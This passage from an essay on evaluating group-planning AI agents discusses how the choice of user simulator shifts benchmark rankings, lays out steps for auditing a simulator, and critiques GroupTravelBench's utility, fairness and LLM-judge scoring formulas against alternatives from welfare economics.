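| Agent | Full disclosure, DeepSeek-V3 users | Full disclosure, GPT-4o-mini users | Partial disclosure, DeepSeek-V3 users | Partial disclosure, GPT-4o-mini users |
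|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 68.6 | 46.1 | 73.8 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 49.5 | 59.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

Success fell by 3 to 28 points when GPT-4o-mini simulated the users. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4o-mini following its negotiation instructions less reliably, and they advise interpreting absolute success rates relative to the simulator used. A simulator can therefore make tasks too hard as well as too easy.

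The agents' ranking also changed, with Qwen3-30B falling from first to last under both kinds of disclosure. Each figure is based on roughly 100 episodes, so small differences between agents could be noise. But under partial disclosure, the 95% confidence interval for the change in Qwen3-30B's score runs from a loss of 40 points to a loss of 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of 8. The intervals don't overlap, so the new simulator almost certainly lowered Qwen3-30B's score more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Designers can't assume that a weak simulator lowers all scores equally and leaves the ranking intact.

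In the scenarios about confidential information, the three agents' rankings stayed the same. This may be because releasing a salary file depends mostly on the agent's judgement, whereas scheduling a meeting requires users to answer questions and negotiate. But the agents' privacy scores were already far apart (77.7, 93.0 and 100.0), so the test could not show whether agents with similar scores would change order.

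GroupTravelBench needs the same kind of test because its simulated travellers and its best agent come from the same model family. Cheng and colleagues use DeepSeek-V4-Flash to play the travellers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro captured more than twice as many of their preferences as any other agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be better at asking questions, but the two related models might also express and interpret preferences in similar ways, which would give it an advantage it wouldn't have with people.

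The reliability checks in the main paper don't address this. They repeat the runs and replace saved tool replies with live ones, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash always plays the travellers. Utility per traveller varied little across three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.17 points. The results are therefore repeatable, but they could be repeatable even if a simulated traveller gave away his budget every time. Rerunning perhaps 100 tasks with travellers played by models from two other families would show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps its lead.

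### What simulated groups leave out

Recent experiments in which AI facilitators joined real group chats show behaviour that simulated groups often lack.

In a real group, someone with useful information may never mention it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose among three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group had to combine them to identify the best candidate. Without a facilitator, groups mentioned on average 1.7 of the 6 privately held facts about the best candidate, and 32.6% of groups agreed on that candidate. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% did. The facilitator, which didn't know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly.

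*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) also found that an AI facilitator can get more people to contribute. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without one.

A real organiser would have to work out whether a traveller who keeps passing after a question is busy, shy or annoyed. GroupTravelBench can't measure this skill well, because it treats repeated passing as a malfunction.

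People also change their minds because of what others in the group say and who says it. In an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990), cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when the others' group identity was neutral, 58% when the others belonged to their own group, and 8% when they belonged to an opposing one. In GroupTravelBench, travellers may address only the agent, so they can't persuade or pressure one another directly.

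An agent can unintentionally amplify this influence. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three divide real money among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they affected where the money went. One charity's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with a facilitator than without. The transcripts suggest that this happened because facilitators often repeated the splits members had proposed, which could turn one person's unusual suggestion into the starting point for everyone. A benchmark whose simulated users have fixed preferences would miss this effect, because hearing a proposal repeated wouldn't change those preferences.

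Designers should run the simulated group without an agent to check whether the users drift towards agreement by themselves. If they do, an agent that does nothing may look like a good mediator. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) simulated chat rooms of 2 to 32 participants with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In rooms with more than about five participants, the messages became more alike and more cheerful as the group grew, though newer models may behave differently.

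People sometimes agree to a compromise just to end a discussion, but GroupTravelBench treats every accepted compromise as sincere. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 people played a repeated game with AI agents and could talk before each choice. In the rounds analysed, 27.6% of players' statements that they would cooperate were followed by the opposite choice. The game rewarded players for breaking their word, and each conversation included only one person, so the rate among friends planning a holiday could be very different.

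Language models seem inclined to take such statements at face value. Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to predict what players would do. When players announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, the models' average estimate of the chance that the players would follow through was 13% without the conversation and 69% after reading it. The players followed through 40% of the time. An agent with the same tendency might record a reluctant "fine" as a settled compromise, and GroupTravelBench would reward it.

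A designer could add some of this behaviour in a controlled way. For example, one simulated traveller could agree in the chat while the hidden record still contained the objection. The traveller would be instructed to admit it if the agent followed up kindly. The benchmark could then measure whether agents notice half-hearted agreement. But the designer would still have to decide how often simulated users do this, and the only way to find a realistic rate is to observe real groups.

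### Auditing a simulator

These studies suggest a procedure that a designer can follow before publishing any scores.

1. **Turn every rule into a check.** Quote the instruction that each check comes from, as Jain and Sandhu do. Use a program wherever possible, for example to confirm that a traveller copied a place name exactly or stopped after two compromises. Use a language model or a person for the rest, such as whether the agent really asked about the preference that the traveller revealed.

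2. **Try the simulator on scripted conversations.** Ask about something outside the table, propose a plan that breaks a firm refusal, request a third compromise, and ask a vague question such as "Any other thoughts?" The right response to each is known in advance, so this exposes faults cheaply. It also shows whether an instruction is ambiguous, in which case the simulator may not be to blame.

3. **Read conversations with several agents.** Include weak agents, because odd questions are the ones most likely to make a simulator improvise. Have two people independently judge each reply for grounding and scope. Report the share of faulty replies and also the share of episodes in which any user broke a rule. Even if 300 independently sampled replies contain no faults, the true rate could still be about 1%.

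4. **Change the model that plays the users.** Rerun a sample of tasks with at least two models from other families, and compare the ranking of the agents as well as their average scores. If agents tend to do best with users from their own family, use a mixture of families or one that none of the agents belongs to. Cost needn't decide the matter: in UserProxyBench, Gemma-31B was nearly as obedient as Gemini-3.5-Flash at less than a third of the price.

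5. **Run a smaller set with real groups.** Zhou and colleagues recommend covering each domain with both easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the main conclusions hold. For group travel, some participants should play the written travellers, which allows a direct comparison with the simulator. Others should be real friends or families planning with their own preferences, since strangers following a script have little reason to give in to each other. Count who speaks and who changes their mind, and ask everyone privately afterwards whether they accept the plan. Opinions alone aren't enough. In the charity experiment, people praised the facilitators for including everyone, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal.

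6. **Keep the faulty episodes.** It is tempting to delete them, but an agent may have caused the fault by asking confusing questions, and deleting those episodes would hide its mistakes. Report the scores with and without them. Publish the simulator's exact model version, instructions and settings along with the audit, and repeat the audit whenever any of these change.

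## Scoring the final outcome

When an episode ends, the scorer compares the finished plan with a table of what each traveller wants and gives each traveller a score. It then combines the scores into figures for the group. This second step is harder to justify, because every way of combining scores implies a view on how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

### GroupTravelBench's three formulas

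*Group Utility* is the average number of points per traveller, after a charge for splitting the group:

$$\text{GU} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_N - S}{N}$$

- $N$ is the number of people in the group.
- $u_i$ is the number of points the plan earns from traveller $i$'s effective preferences, with strong preferences counting for 2 and weak ones for 1.
- $S$ is the total charge for splitting up. Each time the group divides into $K$ parties, the charge grows by $K - 1$ points.

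Splitting into two parties for an afternoon therefore deducts 1 point, and splitting into three deducts 2. Travellers can split up for sights, meals, rests and local journeys, but they have to share hotels and transport between cities. Because the penalty is subtracted from the group's total, a two-way split lowers Group Utility by 0.5 for a couple but by only 0.17 for a group of six. The formula has no term for how long the parties are apart or whether anyone is alone.

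*Group Fairness* compares the traveller with the fewest points to the traveller with the most:

$$\text{GF} = 100 \cdot \frac{\min_i u_i}{\max_i u_i}$$

If everybody has the same positive number of points, Group Fairness is 100. The charge for splitting doesn't enter this formula.

*Plan Validity* is 1 if the plan passes every feasibility check and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{PV} = \mathbf{1}[\text{issues}(\hat{y}) = \emptyset]$$

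Here $\hat{y}$ is the agent's plan, $\text{issues}(\hat{y})$ is the list of checks it fails, and $\emptyset$ is an empty list. Cheng and colleagues use nine checks:

1. A flight or train with a workable timetable covers every journey between cities.
2. Every night away has one hotel booking, with no gaps and no double bookings.
3. Arrival and departure times fit together.
4. Nobody has two activities at the same time.
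5. Travellers reach each sight and restaurant during its opening hours.
6. A local journey connects each place to the next.
7. The events of each day appear in chronological order.
8. Every item has a cost that agrees with what the tools returned.
9. Only members of the group take part, and small children do only what is physically reasonable for them.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, plans for long trips are likely to fail. If an agent includes each local journey 98% of the time, a plan that needs 30 of them has about a 55% chance of including them all. The rule also hides how bad a plan is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out about 42,000 local journeys in 1,950 runs, or roughly 22 per run, but a plan missing just one taxi ride would also score 0. Reporting the number of failures of each kind alongside the pass rate would show the difference.

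These failures do not lower a plan's Group Utility. A plan can earn 2 points for a must-see museum that is closed when the travellers arrive. Since few plans pass all nine checks, most of the utility in the published results comes from plans that nobody could follow exactly as written. A designer could instead give points only for activities that the travellers can reach and enter.

### Scoring the museum example

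The three friends planning a day out can illustrate the formulas. A insists on the museum and would like hotpot, B insists on a hike and would like noodles, and C would like the museum but refuses hotpot. B at first refuses the museum, then agrees to drop the refusal. Suppose the day has room for one outing and one meal.

| Plan | Preferences used | A | B | C | Split charge | Group Utility | Group Fairness |
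|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, then noodles | Original | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | −50 |
| Museum, then noodles | Effective | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 50 |
| Hike, then noodles | Either | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B hikes while A and C visit the museum, then noodles together | Either | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 33 |

In the first row, B loses 2 points for the museum and gains 1 for the noodles. In the second row, B doesn't lose the 2 points because the refusal is no longer in the table.

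The choice of table reverses the order of the first two plans. The hike beats the museum by 1.00 to 0.67 on the original preferences, but the museum wins by 1.33 to 1.00 on the effective preferences, even though the day itself is the same in both cases. B's agreement was worth 2 points to the agent, as much as fulfilling somebody's strongest wish. An agent scored only on effective preferences can therefore raise its score by finding a better plan or by getting people to object to less.

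Splitting the group gives the best Group Utility on both tables, and it needs no concession from anyone.

The scoring also affects whom the agent has reason to ask for concessions. A concession raises a plan's score only if it removes a penalty, so the agent can gain by asking people with refusals, budgets or limits on pace. It would gain nothing by getting A to give up the museum, because an unfulfilled must carries no penalty. The agent can leave the museum out without discussing it with A.

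### Whether a concession should raise the score

One objection to counting the museum visit as a violation is that B agreed to it. Friends settle most plans this way, and if B has decided that the museum is acceptable, penalizing the visit disregards B's judgment about their own day. Scoring only on original preferences would also fail to reward mediation, because an agent that resolved the conflict to everyone's satisfaction would get the same score as one that ignored B's objection.

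This is a good argument when the people are real and free to say no. It is weaker in GroupTravelBench, where B's consent would mostly reflect a setting the designers chose in advance. Yang and colleagues say researchers still need to compare ways of settling conflicts between users, including consent mechanisms, hierarchies and negotiation.

A benchmark can report the scores from both tables, together with a *concession loss* for each user. This is the total points attached to preferences that the user gave up and the final plan did not satisfy. In the museum plan, B's concession loss is 2 and the others' is 0. If the agent had obtained B's agreement but split the group anyway, B's loss would be 0, because B would not have had to visit the museum.

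Subtracting each user's original score from their effective score can miss a loss, though it may seem simpler. It gives the right answer for B, 1 − (−1) = 2. But suppose A had agreed to give up the museum and the group went hiking. A would score 0 on both tables, so the difference would be 0 even though A had lost the thing A wanted most. A log of every change, as suggested earlier, would record this loss.

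Points are also a crude measure of budget increases. Raising a budget by 10 yuan and raising it by 3,000 both count as giving up a strong preference, so it would help to report the amount as well.

Separate figures for each person matter because a group total can hide who gave way. The total is 6 points whether three friends concede 2 points each or one of them concedes all 6.

### Where the fairness ratio goes wrong

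Group Fairness can fall when a plan improves. In the points used to calculate the ratio, A and C score the same under the split plan as under the museum plan with B's consent, and B scores two points more. Group Fairness drops from 50 to 33 because the highest score has risen, so an agent maximising this measure would cancel B's hike.

A related problem is that Group Fairness gives a perfect score to a plan that is equally bad for everyone. A plan worth 1 point to each of three friends scores 100, while one worth 10, 9 and 8 points scores 80. Cheng and colleagues also report Group Utility, which would show that the first plan is worth less, but anyone comparing agents on fairness alone would wrongly prefer the agent that produced it.

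Zero and negative scores make the ratio hard to interpret, and Cheng and colleagues give no rule for them:

- If the lowest score is 0 and the highest is positive, Group Fairness is 0, however well the other travellers do.
- If one traveller is below zero and another above, the result is negative, like the −50 in the museum example.
- If two travellers have −4 and −1, the formula gives 400, far above what should be the maximum.
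- If the highest score is 0, the formula requires dividing by zero.

The ratio also treats people with few wishes as if they had been neglected. In the split plan, C gets only 1 point, but C had only one wish and the plan fulfils it. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey of fairness in systems that suggest items such as films, describes a measure that avoids part of this problem. A group member's utility is the sum of their ratings for the recommended items, divided by the largest sum the rating scale allows, so everyone's utility has the same upper limit.

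For the museum example, a similar correction is to divide each person's points by the most they could get from a day planned only for them. That maximum is 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

| Plan, on effective preferences | A | B | C | Lowest divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, then noodles | 67% | 33% | 100% | 33 |
| Hike, then noodles | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Split, then noodles together | 67% | 100% | 100% | 67 |

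With the correction, the split plan is fairer than the museum plan, the reverse of the uncorrected result. But the correction also gives more influence to people with short lists of wishes. C's mild liking for the museum now counts as much as everything A wants combined. Without the correction, people with long lists tend to look well served.

Group Fairness is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero, which is not entirely clear in GroupTravelBench. Cheng and colleagues' table of fields lists only a penalty for the budget and the two limits on pace, but their instructions to the agent list the same limits under "satisfied +2 / violated −2". If staying within each limit earned 2 points, everyone on a trip that met all three would gain 6. The scores in the split plan would rise from 2, 3 and 1 to 8, 9 and 7, and Group Fairness would rise from 33 to 78, even though the plan was the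 same.

Larger groups tend to get lower ratios even if the agent treats each person just as well. Suppose every traveller's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15. In a pair, the lowest score averages 8.3 and the highest 11.7, a ratio of 71. In a group of six, the averages are 6.4 and 13.6, a ratio of 47. Cheng and colleagues found that Group Fairness fell from about 75 for pairs to about 35 for groups of six, and attributed this to the difficulty of coordinating more people. This arithmetic probably explains some of the fall. A designer could separate the two effects by calculating the ratio for randomly chosen pairs within each large group and comparing it with the ratio for real pairs on similar trips.

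Finally, the agents weren't told to aim for this kind of fairness. They were instructed to make a plan that satisfies everyone as far as possible, but the goal was defined as maximising the sum of all users' points. In the museum example, an agent that followed this goal would split the group and get a lower Group Fairness score than one that took everybody to the museum. A low score can therefore mean that the agent pursued the goal it was given.

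### The lowest score, the product and Pareto efficiency

Economists who study how to divide things combine people's utilities in several other ways. *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) defines three of the most common. *Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of the utilities, which ranks plans for a given group in the same order as the average. *Egalitarian welfare* is the lowest utility anyone gets, a standard often associated with the philosopher John Rawls. *Nash welfare* is the $n$th root of the product of the utilities, where $n$ is the number of people. Taking the root makes groups of different sizes easier to compare but doesn't change which plan scores highest for a given group.

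Before applying the three measures to the museum example, the scorer has to decide how to divide the penalty for splitting up among the friends. If it isn't assigned to anyone, all three measures will tend to favour everyone going their own way. In the table below, the three friends share the penalty equally, so each loses a third of a point.

| Plan, on effective preferences | Points for A, B and C | Average | Lowest | Product |
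|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, then noodles | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Hike, then noodles | 0, 3, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Split, then noodles together | 1.67, 2.67, 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.96 |

The split has the higher average and product of scores, but the museum has the higher minimum score because C already has what C wants there and would only lose if the group split up.

**The lowest score** is easy to explain, still makes sense when utilities are negative, and doesn't reward equal misery, since a plan that gives everyone 8 beats one that gives everyone 1. However, it ignores everyone except the worst-off person. A plan worth 1, 1 and 2 to three people ties with one worth 1, 9 and 9. A common remedy is to break ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Even then, the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to everybody else, which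 seems too strict for choosing a restaurant.

**The product** is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) traces it to John Nash's work on bargaining and describes all three as members of one family, the *power means*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ sets how much weight the measure gives to low scores. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. It approaches Nash welfare as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. For example, scores of 10, 10 and 1 have the same average as 7, 7 and 7, but their Nash welfare is 4.6 instead of 7.

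*Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* (2022) lists three attractive properties of the product. It is *symmetric*, so it doesn't matter which person has which utility. It satisfies the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, so moving some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the product, provided the transfer is not too large. It is also *scale-free*, so multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same number never changes which plan has the highest product.

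The product works badly with the points in GroupTravelBench, however, because they can be negative. Scores of −2, −3 and 1 multiply to 6, which is higher than the product for any plan in the table. For this kind of reason, *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* considers Nash welfare only where nobody's utility is negative. Adding a constant to every score would remove the negative numbers but could change the winner. For two travellers, a plan with scores of 4 and 3 beats a plan with scores of 1 and 9, by 12 to 9. Adding 5 to each score makes the second plan win, by 84 to 72.

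Nash avoided this arbitrariness by measuring each party's utility relative to what they would get if the negotiations failed. A designer could similarly decide what the group would do without the agent, such as book a standard package tour, and score each traveller's gain over that. The designer would still need a separate rule for anyone who ended up worse off than on the package tour.

**Pareto efficiency** is a minimum standard rather than a score. A plan meets it if no other possible plan would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. The split plan would give A and C more than the hike with noodles, but B's score would fall from 3 to 2.67 because of the shared charge. The hike therefore fails this test only if B doesn't mind splitting up.

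*Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) proves that maximising Nash welfare leads to a Pareto-efficient result when everyone receives the same number of items. If all utilities are positive, any change that helped one person and hurt nobody would raise the product of their utilities, so that product could not already have been at its maximum. Maximising the fairness ratio doesn't guarantee Pareto efficiency, as B's hike showed.

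A Pareto-efficient plan can still be unfair. Giving one traveller everything can be efficient, because any change would make that traveller worse off. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) use a stronger standard, called *Lorenz efficiency*, in their work on fair recommendations of things like films and dating partners. To apply it, an evaluator adds up the points of the worst-off person under each plan, then of the worst-off two, and so on. One plan beats another if its total is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more.

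Lorenz efficiency favours sharing, but it doesn't reward a plan for leaving everyone equally badly off. It compares running totals of people's scores, starting with the worst-off person. Scores of 7, 7 and 7 give totals of 7, 14 and 21, which beat the 1, 11 and 21 from scores of 10, 10 and 1. But scores of 1, 1 and 1 give totals of only 1, 2 and 3, and lose to scores of 10, 9 and 8, which give 8, 17 and 27. Its drawback is that many pairs of plans have no winner. For example, neither the museum plan nor the split plan wins, because the museum plan is better for the worst-off person and the split plan is better for the group as a whole.

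A designer can score efficiency by measuring how far a plan falls short of the best available trade-offs. *Fairness-Aware Group Recommendation with Pareto-Efficiency* (2017) treats the group's overall satisfaction and the balance between its members as separate goals, and looks for recommendations that can't improve one without worsening the other. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) evaluates recommender systems by their distance from such trade-offs. Its algorithm starts with the most relevant recommendations, then repeatedly replaces the most frequently recommended item with a neglected one and records how relevance and fairness change.

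Fairness in that work means fairness to the items, but the procedure could be adapted to travellers. Starting from the plan with the most points, a program could keep swapping activities to help whichever traveller has the fewest. An agent's score would be the distance between its plan and the resulting series of plans. This would show whether a high total justified an unequal plan or the plan was simply poor.

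For most benchmarks, it's enough to replace the ratio with the lowest individual score, both in points and as a share of the most that person could have scored, and to publish every traveller's score. Other researchers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### What it means to compare two people's points

Adding A's 2 points to B's 2 points assumes that they represent equal benefits. GroupTravelBench stipulates this by making a "must" worth 2 points to everyone, twice as much as a "prefer". But A might insist on visiting the museum out of mild curiosity, while B refuses because of a terrible experience there.

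Suppose B feels everything twice as strongly as the others, so B's points should count double. The museum plan with B's consent is then worth 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67, while the hike is worth 0, 6 and 0, an average of 2.00. The hike now wins, even on the effective preferences. Only the assumption about how B's feelings compare with other people's has changed, since B said and did the same things as before.

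The measures differ in how much they depend on such assumptions.

| Measure | What it assumes about different people's points |
|---|---|
| Sum or average | One extra point means the same gain for everyone |
| Lowest score | The same score means the same level of satisfaction for everyone |
| Lowest divided by highest | The same, and also that zero is a meaningful starting point |
| Product | Each person has a meaningful zero, but one person's points needn't be worth the same as another's |
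| Pareto efficiency | Nothing, since it compares each person only with themselves |

Doubling B's points doubles the product for every plan, so the ranking stays the same. This makes the product appealing when nobody knows how strongly different people feel. Dividing each person's points by their own maximum still assumes that everyone's ideal day is equally valuable.

Lin and colleagues built the difficulty of comparing people's scales into one of their tasks, in which two organisers match eight reviewers with eight papers. Each organiser sees some of the scores for how well a reviewer suits a paper, all multiplied by a hidden constant specific to that organiser. The two can't usefully exchange numbers, but they can say that one reviewer is much better than another. The software scores the final match on the original scale. In other group benchmarks, too, the common scale usually exists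 because the designers invented it.

Equal weights can still be a sensible rule, because they treat every traveller alike and no one can gain influence by sounding more upset than the others. But choosing them is a decision about fairness, and the benchmark's documentation should say so. Muses-Bench does this by stating that the weights between users come from outside the conversation. Rescoring the same plans with each person's points doubled in turn would show how much the ranking of agents depends on the weights.

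### Why Group Utility has no known maximum

A Group Utility of 10 could be excellent for one trip and poor for another. A designer needs to know the score of the best possible plan to tell which, but Cheng and colleagues say there are too many possible itineraries for them to find that plan.

Choosing four of a city's 100 most popular sights and putting them in order gives about 94 million possible plans for a day, before adding meals, hotels, transport or the ways the group could split up. These choices also affect one another. A cheaper hotel might leave money for a sight but add an hour of travel, which could break somebody's limit on active hours or make the group miss the last entry to a museum. A program therefore can't just find the best choice for each day and add them up.

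The points available also vary between tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that Group Utility rises with group size even as fairness falls, because larger groups in their benchmark tend to take longer trips to more cities, which offer more chances to fulfil wishes. So a higher average on the hard tasks doesn't mean that the agents planned them better.

A rough substitute for the maximum score is the sum of all the wishes in the preference tables, which is about 19 points per traveller if each entry counts once. The true maximum must be lower, because travellers disagree and days are short, so no plan could fulfil every wish. The strongest agent scored 10.5 points per traveller, a little over half of this ceiling. A feasible plan with that score would be more than halfway to the best possible score, and perhaps much closer. But the benchmark also gives points to infeasible plans, so even this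 conclusion may overstate the agent's performance.

Group Utility has no maximum, so Cheng and colleagues can't convert it to a scale from 0 to 100. They report it separately and average their other four measures.

### Normalising when a program can find the best result

Smaller tasks allow a cleaner solution. In the flight-booking task that Lin and colleagues built for two travellers, a program can try every pair of flights. If each traveller had 20 options, there would be only 400 pairs. The scorer then places the chosen pair on a scale between the worst and the best:

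$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{chosen} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

If the best pair is worth 8 points, the worst −4 and the chosen pair 5, the score is 9 / 12 = 0.75. This method works with negative values and makes tasks with different ranges of points easier to compare. But the score depends on the worst option, which may be one nobody would consider. If the worst pair were worth −40, the same choice would score 0.94.

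Lin and colleagues also report the average score of a random proposal and the scores of human pairs, so readers can tell whether a score of 0.75 is close to human performance or close to guessing. Human pairs reached about 90% of the maximum in the reviewer task and in a task about planning a city outing.

The best result to score against depends on what the participants could have known. In the reviewer task, the two organisers each see only part of the table of scores, and some entries are hidden from both. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the final match with the best one the organisers could have found by pooling what they knew and using expected values for anything still hidden. This avoids penalising them for missing facts that no conversation could have revealed. In group travel, the travellers collectively know all their preferences, so the fair comparison is a plan made with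 everyone's complete table.

Meetings are also small enough to search, since five working days with 16 half-hour slots each have only 80 possible starting times. Yang and colleagues therefore report both the success rate and the share of the best attainable utility. In the full-disclosure meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 66.4% of the time but achieved 81.2% of the best attainable utility. The utility share is probably higher because it gives partial credit for a time that suits most people. Both measures are useful because a meeting may be worthless if someone essential can't attend.

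Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* uses a similar scale for an agent that arranges a meeting on behalf of one person. It considers only times when both sides are free. The best of these for the agent's user scores 1, and the best for the other side scores 0. If three times are free and the user values them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, choosing the middle one scores (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.43. In Microsoft's tests, agents nearly always booked a meeting but scored below 0.5 on average, a weakness that the completion rate alone would not have shown.

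This score suits an advocate better than an organiser who serves both sides. In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the other person's values are the reverse of the user's, so whatever one gains the other loses. A group benchmark could calculate the same kind of score for every traveller to show whose ideal plan the result most resembles. *SocialReasoning-Bench* also notes that the method needs clear limits on the possible outcomes, which a week's holiday lacks.

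Compromises complicate normalisation because they can change which plan is best. Suppose the three friends refuse to split up. On the original preferences, their best day is the hike with noodles, worth 3 points in total. Once B accepts the museum, the best day is the museum with noodles, worth 4. If the scorer divides by the value of the best plan on the effective preferences, an agent that obtained and used the concession gets 4 / 4, and an agent that never asked and chose the hike gets 3 / 3. Both score 100%, so obtaining the concession doesn't raise the score. Dividing by the original best value instead gives the first agent 4 / 3, or 133%, which reflects the benefit of the concession, and B's concession cost shows that B made it.

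When a trip has too many possible plans to search completely, a designer can compare agents' plans with the best one found so far. Cheng and colleagues mention that solver-based methods, which translate a task into precise constraints for a program to satisfy, have passed more than 97% of the tasks in TravelPlanner, a benchmark with one traveller per trip. A solver with access to every traveller's full table could spend several hours searching for a strong group plan. That plan would have to pass the same feasibility checks as any other, and it might not be optimal. If an agent later beat it, the designer would replace the reference plan and recalculate earlier scores, so each score should be published with the version of the reference plans used.

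## Scoring the dialogue

A program can score a finished plan without reading the conversation behind it. If the boyfriend on the Hainan trip first refuses to visit Nanshan Temple and later agrees, the plan earns the same points whether the agent asked him once or pestered him until he gave in. A benchmark needs a process score to tell these two agents apart.

### Counts, grades and measures of change

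Most process measures are of three kinds.

| Kind | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of events | Questions asked, rounds used, compromises requested | Whether an event was useful or considerate |
| Grades by an LLM judge | How well the agent handled a conflict, from 1 to 5 | Anything the judge misreads, and whether the plan works |
| Measures of change | How far agreement rose after the agent spoke | Whether the agent caused the change, and at whose expense |

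Counts are easy to compute and repeatable, but they don't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Cheng and colleagues tell agents in GroupTravelBench to ask about specific matters, such as a traveller's budget, and give "Anything else to add?" as an example of a bad question. A count would treat both kinds of question the same. They also found a correlation of about 0.85 between tool calls and Group Utility across eight agents, but including a ninth, Qwen3-4B without reasoning, lowers it to about 0.6. That agent made 30.1 calls per task, almost as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33.8, but its plans were worth 6.1 points per traveller, compared with 10.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

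An LLM judge can tell a vague question from a specific one, but a pleasant conversation can mislead it. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models on everyday coordination between two people. In one example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo sounds supportive if he offers to take over, but Maya may be able to present and want only a review of her slides. After each conversation, both sides separately record the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks that the records match and satisfy both people's private conditions, and an LLM judge checks that the conversation supports the plan.

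Another LLM grade measured how well the agent had achieved its goal. Of the conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10 on this grade, 36% failed one or both checks. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 9.61 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.54, but Luna passed both checks in 52.1% of tasks and Gemini in 82.5%.

Measures of change come closer to showing an agent's influence. But agreement can also rise because the parties were already moving towards each other, and a rise doesn't show who gave way.

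### GroupTravelBench's five grades

Cheng and colleagues have Gemini-3-Flash read each transcript and grade five aspects from 1 to 5. It must quote specific messages as evidence.

- **Hallucination:** whether every price, place name and time comes from a tool's reply, and whether the agent admits uncertainty.
- **Tool use:** whether the agent calls tools in a sensible order, avoids needless calls and uses the results.
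- **Interaction:** whether the agent tags the right person, asks specific and natural questions, and is neither pushy nor passive.
- **Conflict coordination:** whether the agent notices conflicts unprompted, mediates fairly and considers quieter users.
- **Plan humanization:** whether the plan leaves time for meals and rest, varies from day to day and suits older people and children.

Only the grades for interaction and conflict coordination are entirely about the dialogue. Plan humanization measures the outcome, but Cheng and colleagues leave it to a judge because a program can't easily check it. They forbid the judge to grade what programs already check, such as format and arithmetic. Some overlap remains, since an invented price in the plan can both lower the hallucination grade and fail the Plan Validity check on costs.

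A second judge then reviews the first judge's reasoning and gives it a score from 1 to 5, which scales the result:

$$\text{judge score} = 100 \cdot \frac{m}{5} \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5}{5}, \qquad g_d = \frac{r_d - 1}{4}$$

Here $r_d$ is the first judge's grade for aspect $d$, $g_d$ is that grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the second judge's score.

Suppose an agent gets grades of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4. These become 0.75, 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.75. If the second judge awards 5, the final score is 75. If it awards 4, the final score is 75 × 4/5 = 60. Losing one point from the second judge therefore lowers this agent's score as much as losing three points on the individual grades, where each point is worth 5.

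The second judge can lower a score but never raise it. If it found the first judge's grades too harsh, the formula would lower the score even further. A better design would let the second judge propose corrected grades.

This flaw hardly affected the published results, because the second judge gave a 5 in 98.4% of 15,596 cases and reduced the multiplier by only 0.4% on average. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the first judge's reasoning was almost always well grounded. But both judges are the same model, so the second may miss errors for the same reasons the first made them. A designer could test this by planting errors in some of the first judge's verdicts and checking whether the second judge gives those verdicts lower scores.

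The overall score is also a poor guide to conversational skill. All five aspects have equal weight, but agents differed most on hallucination, where their average scores ranged from 16 to 87 out of 100, and least on interaction. Differences in the overall score therefore reflect invented facts more than the quality of the dialogue, so publishing the five grades separately helps.

### Checking the judge against people

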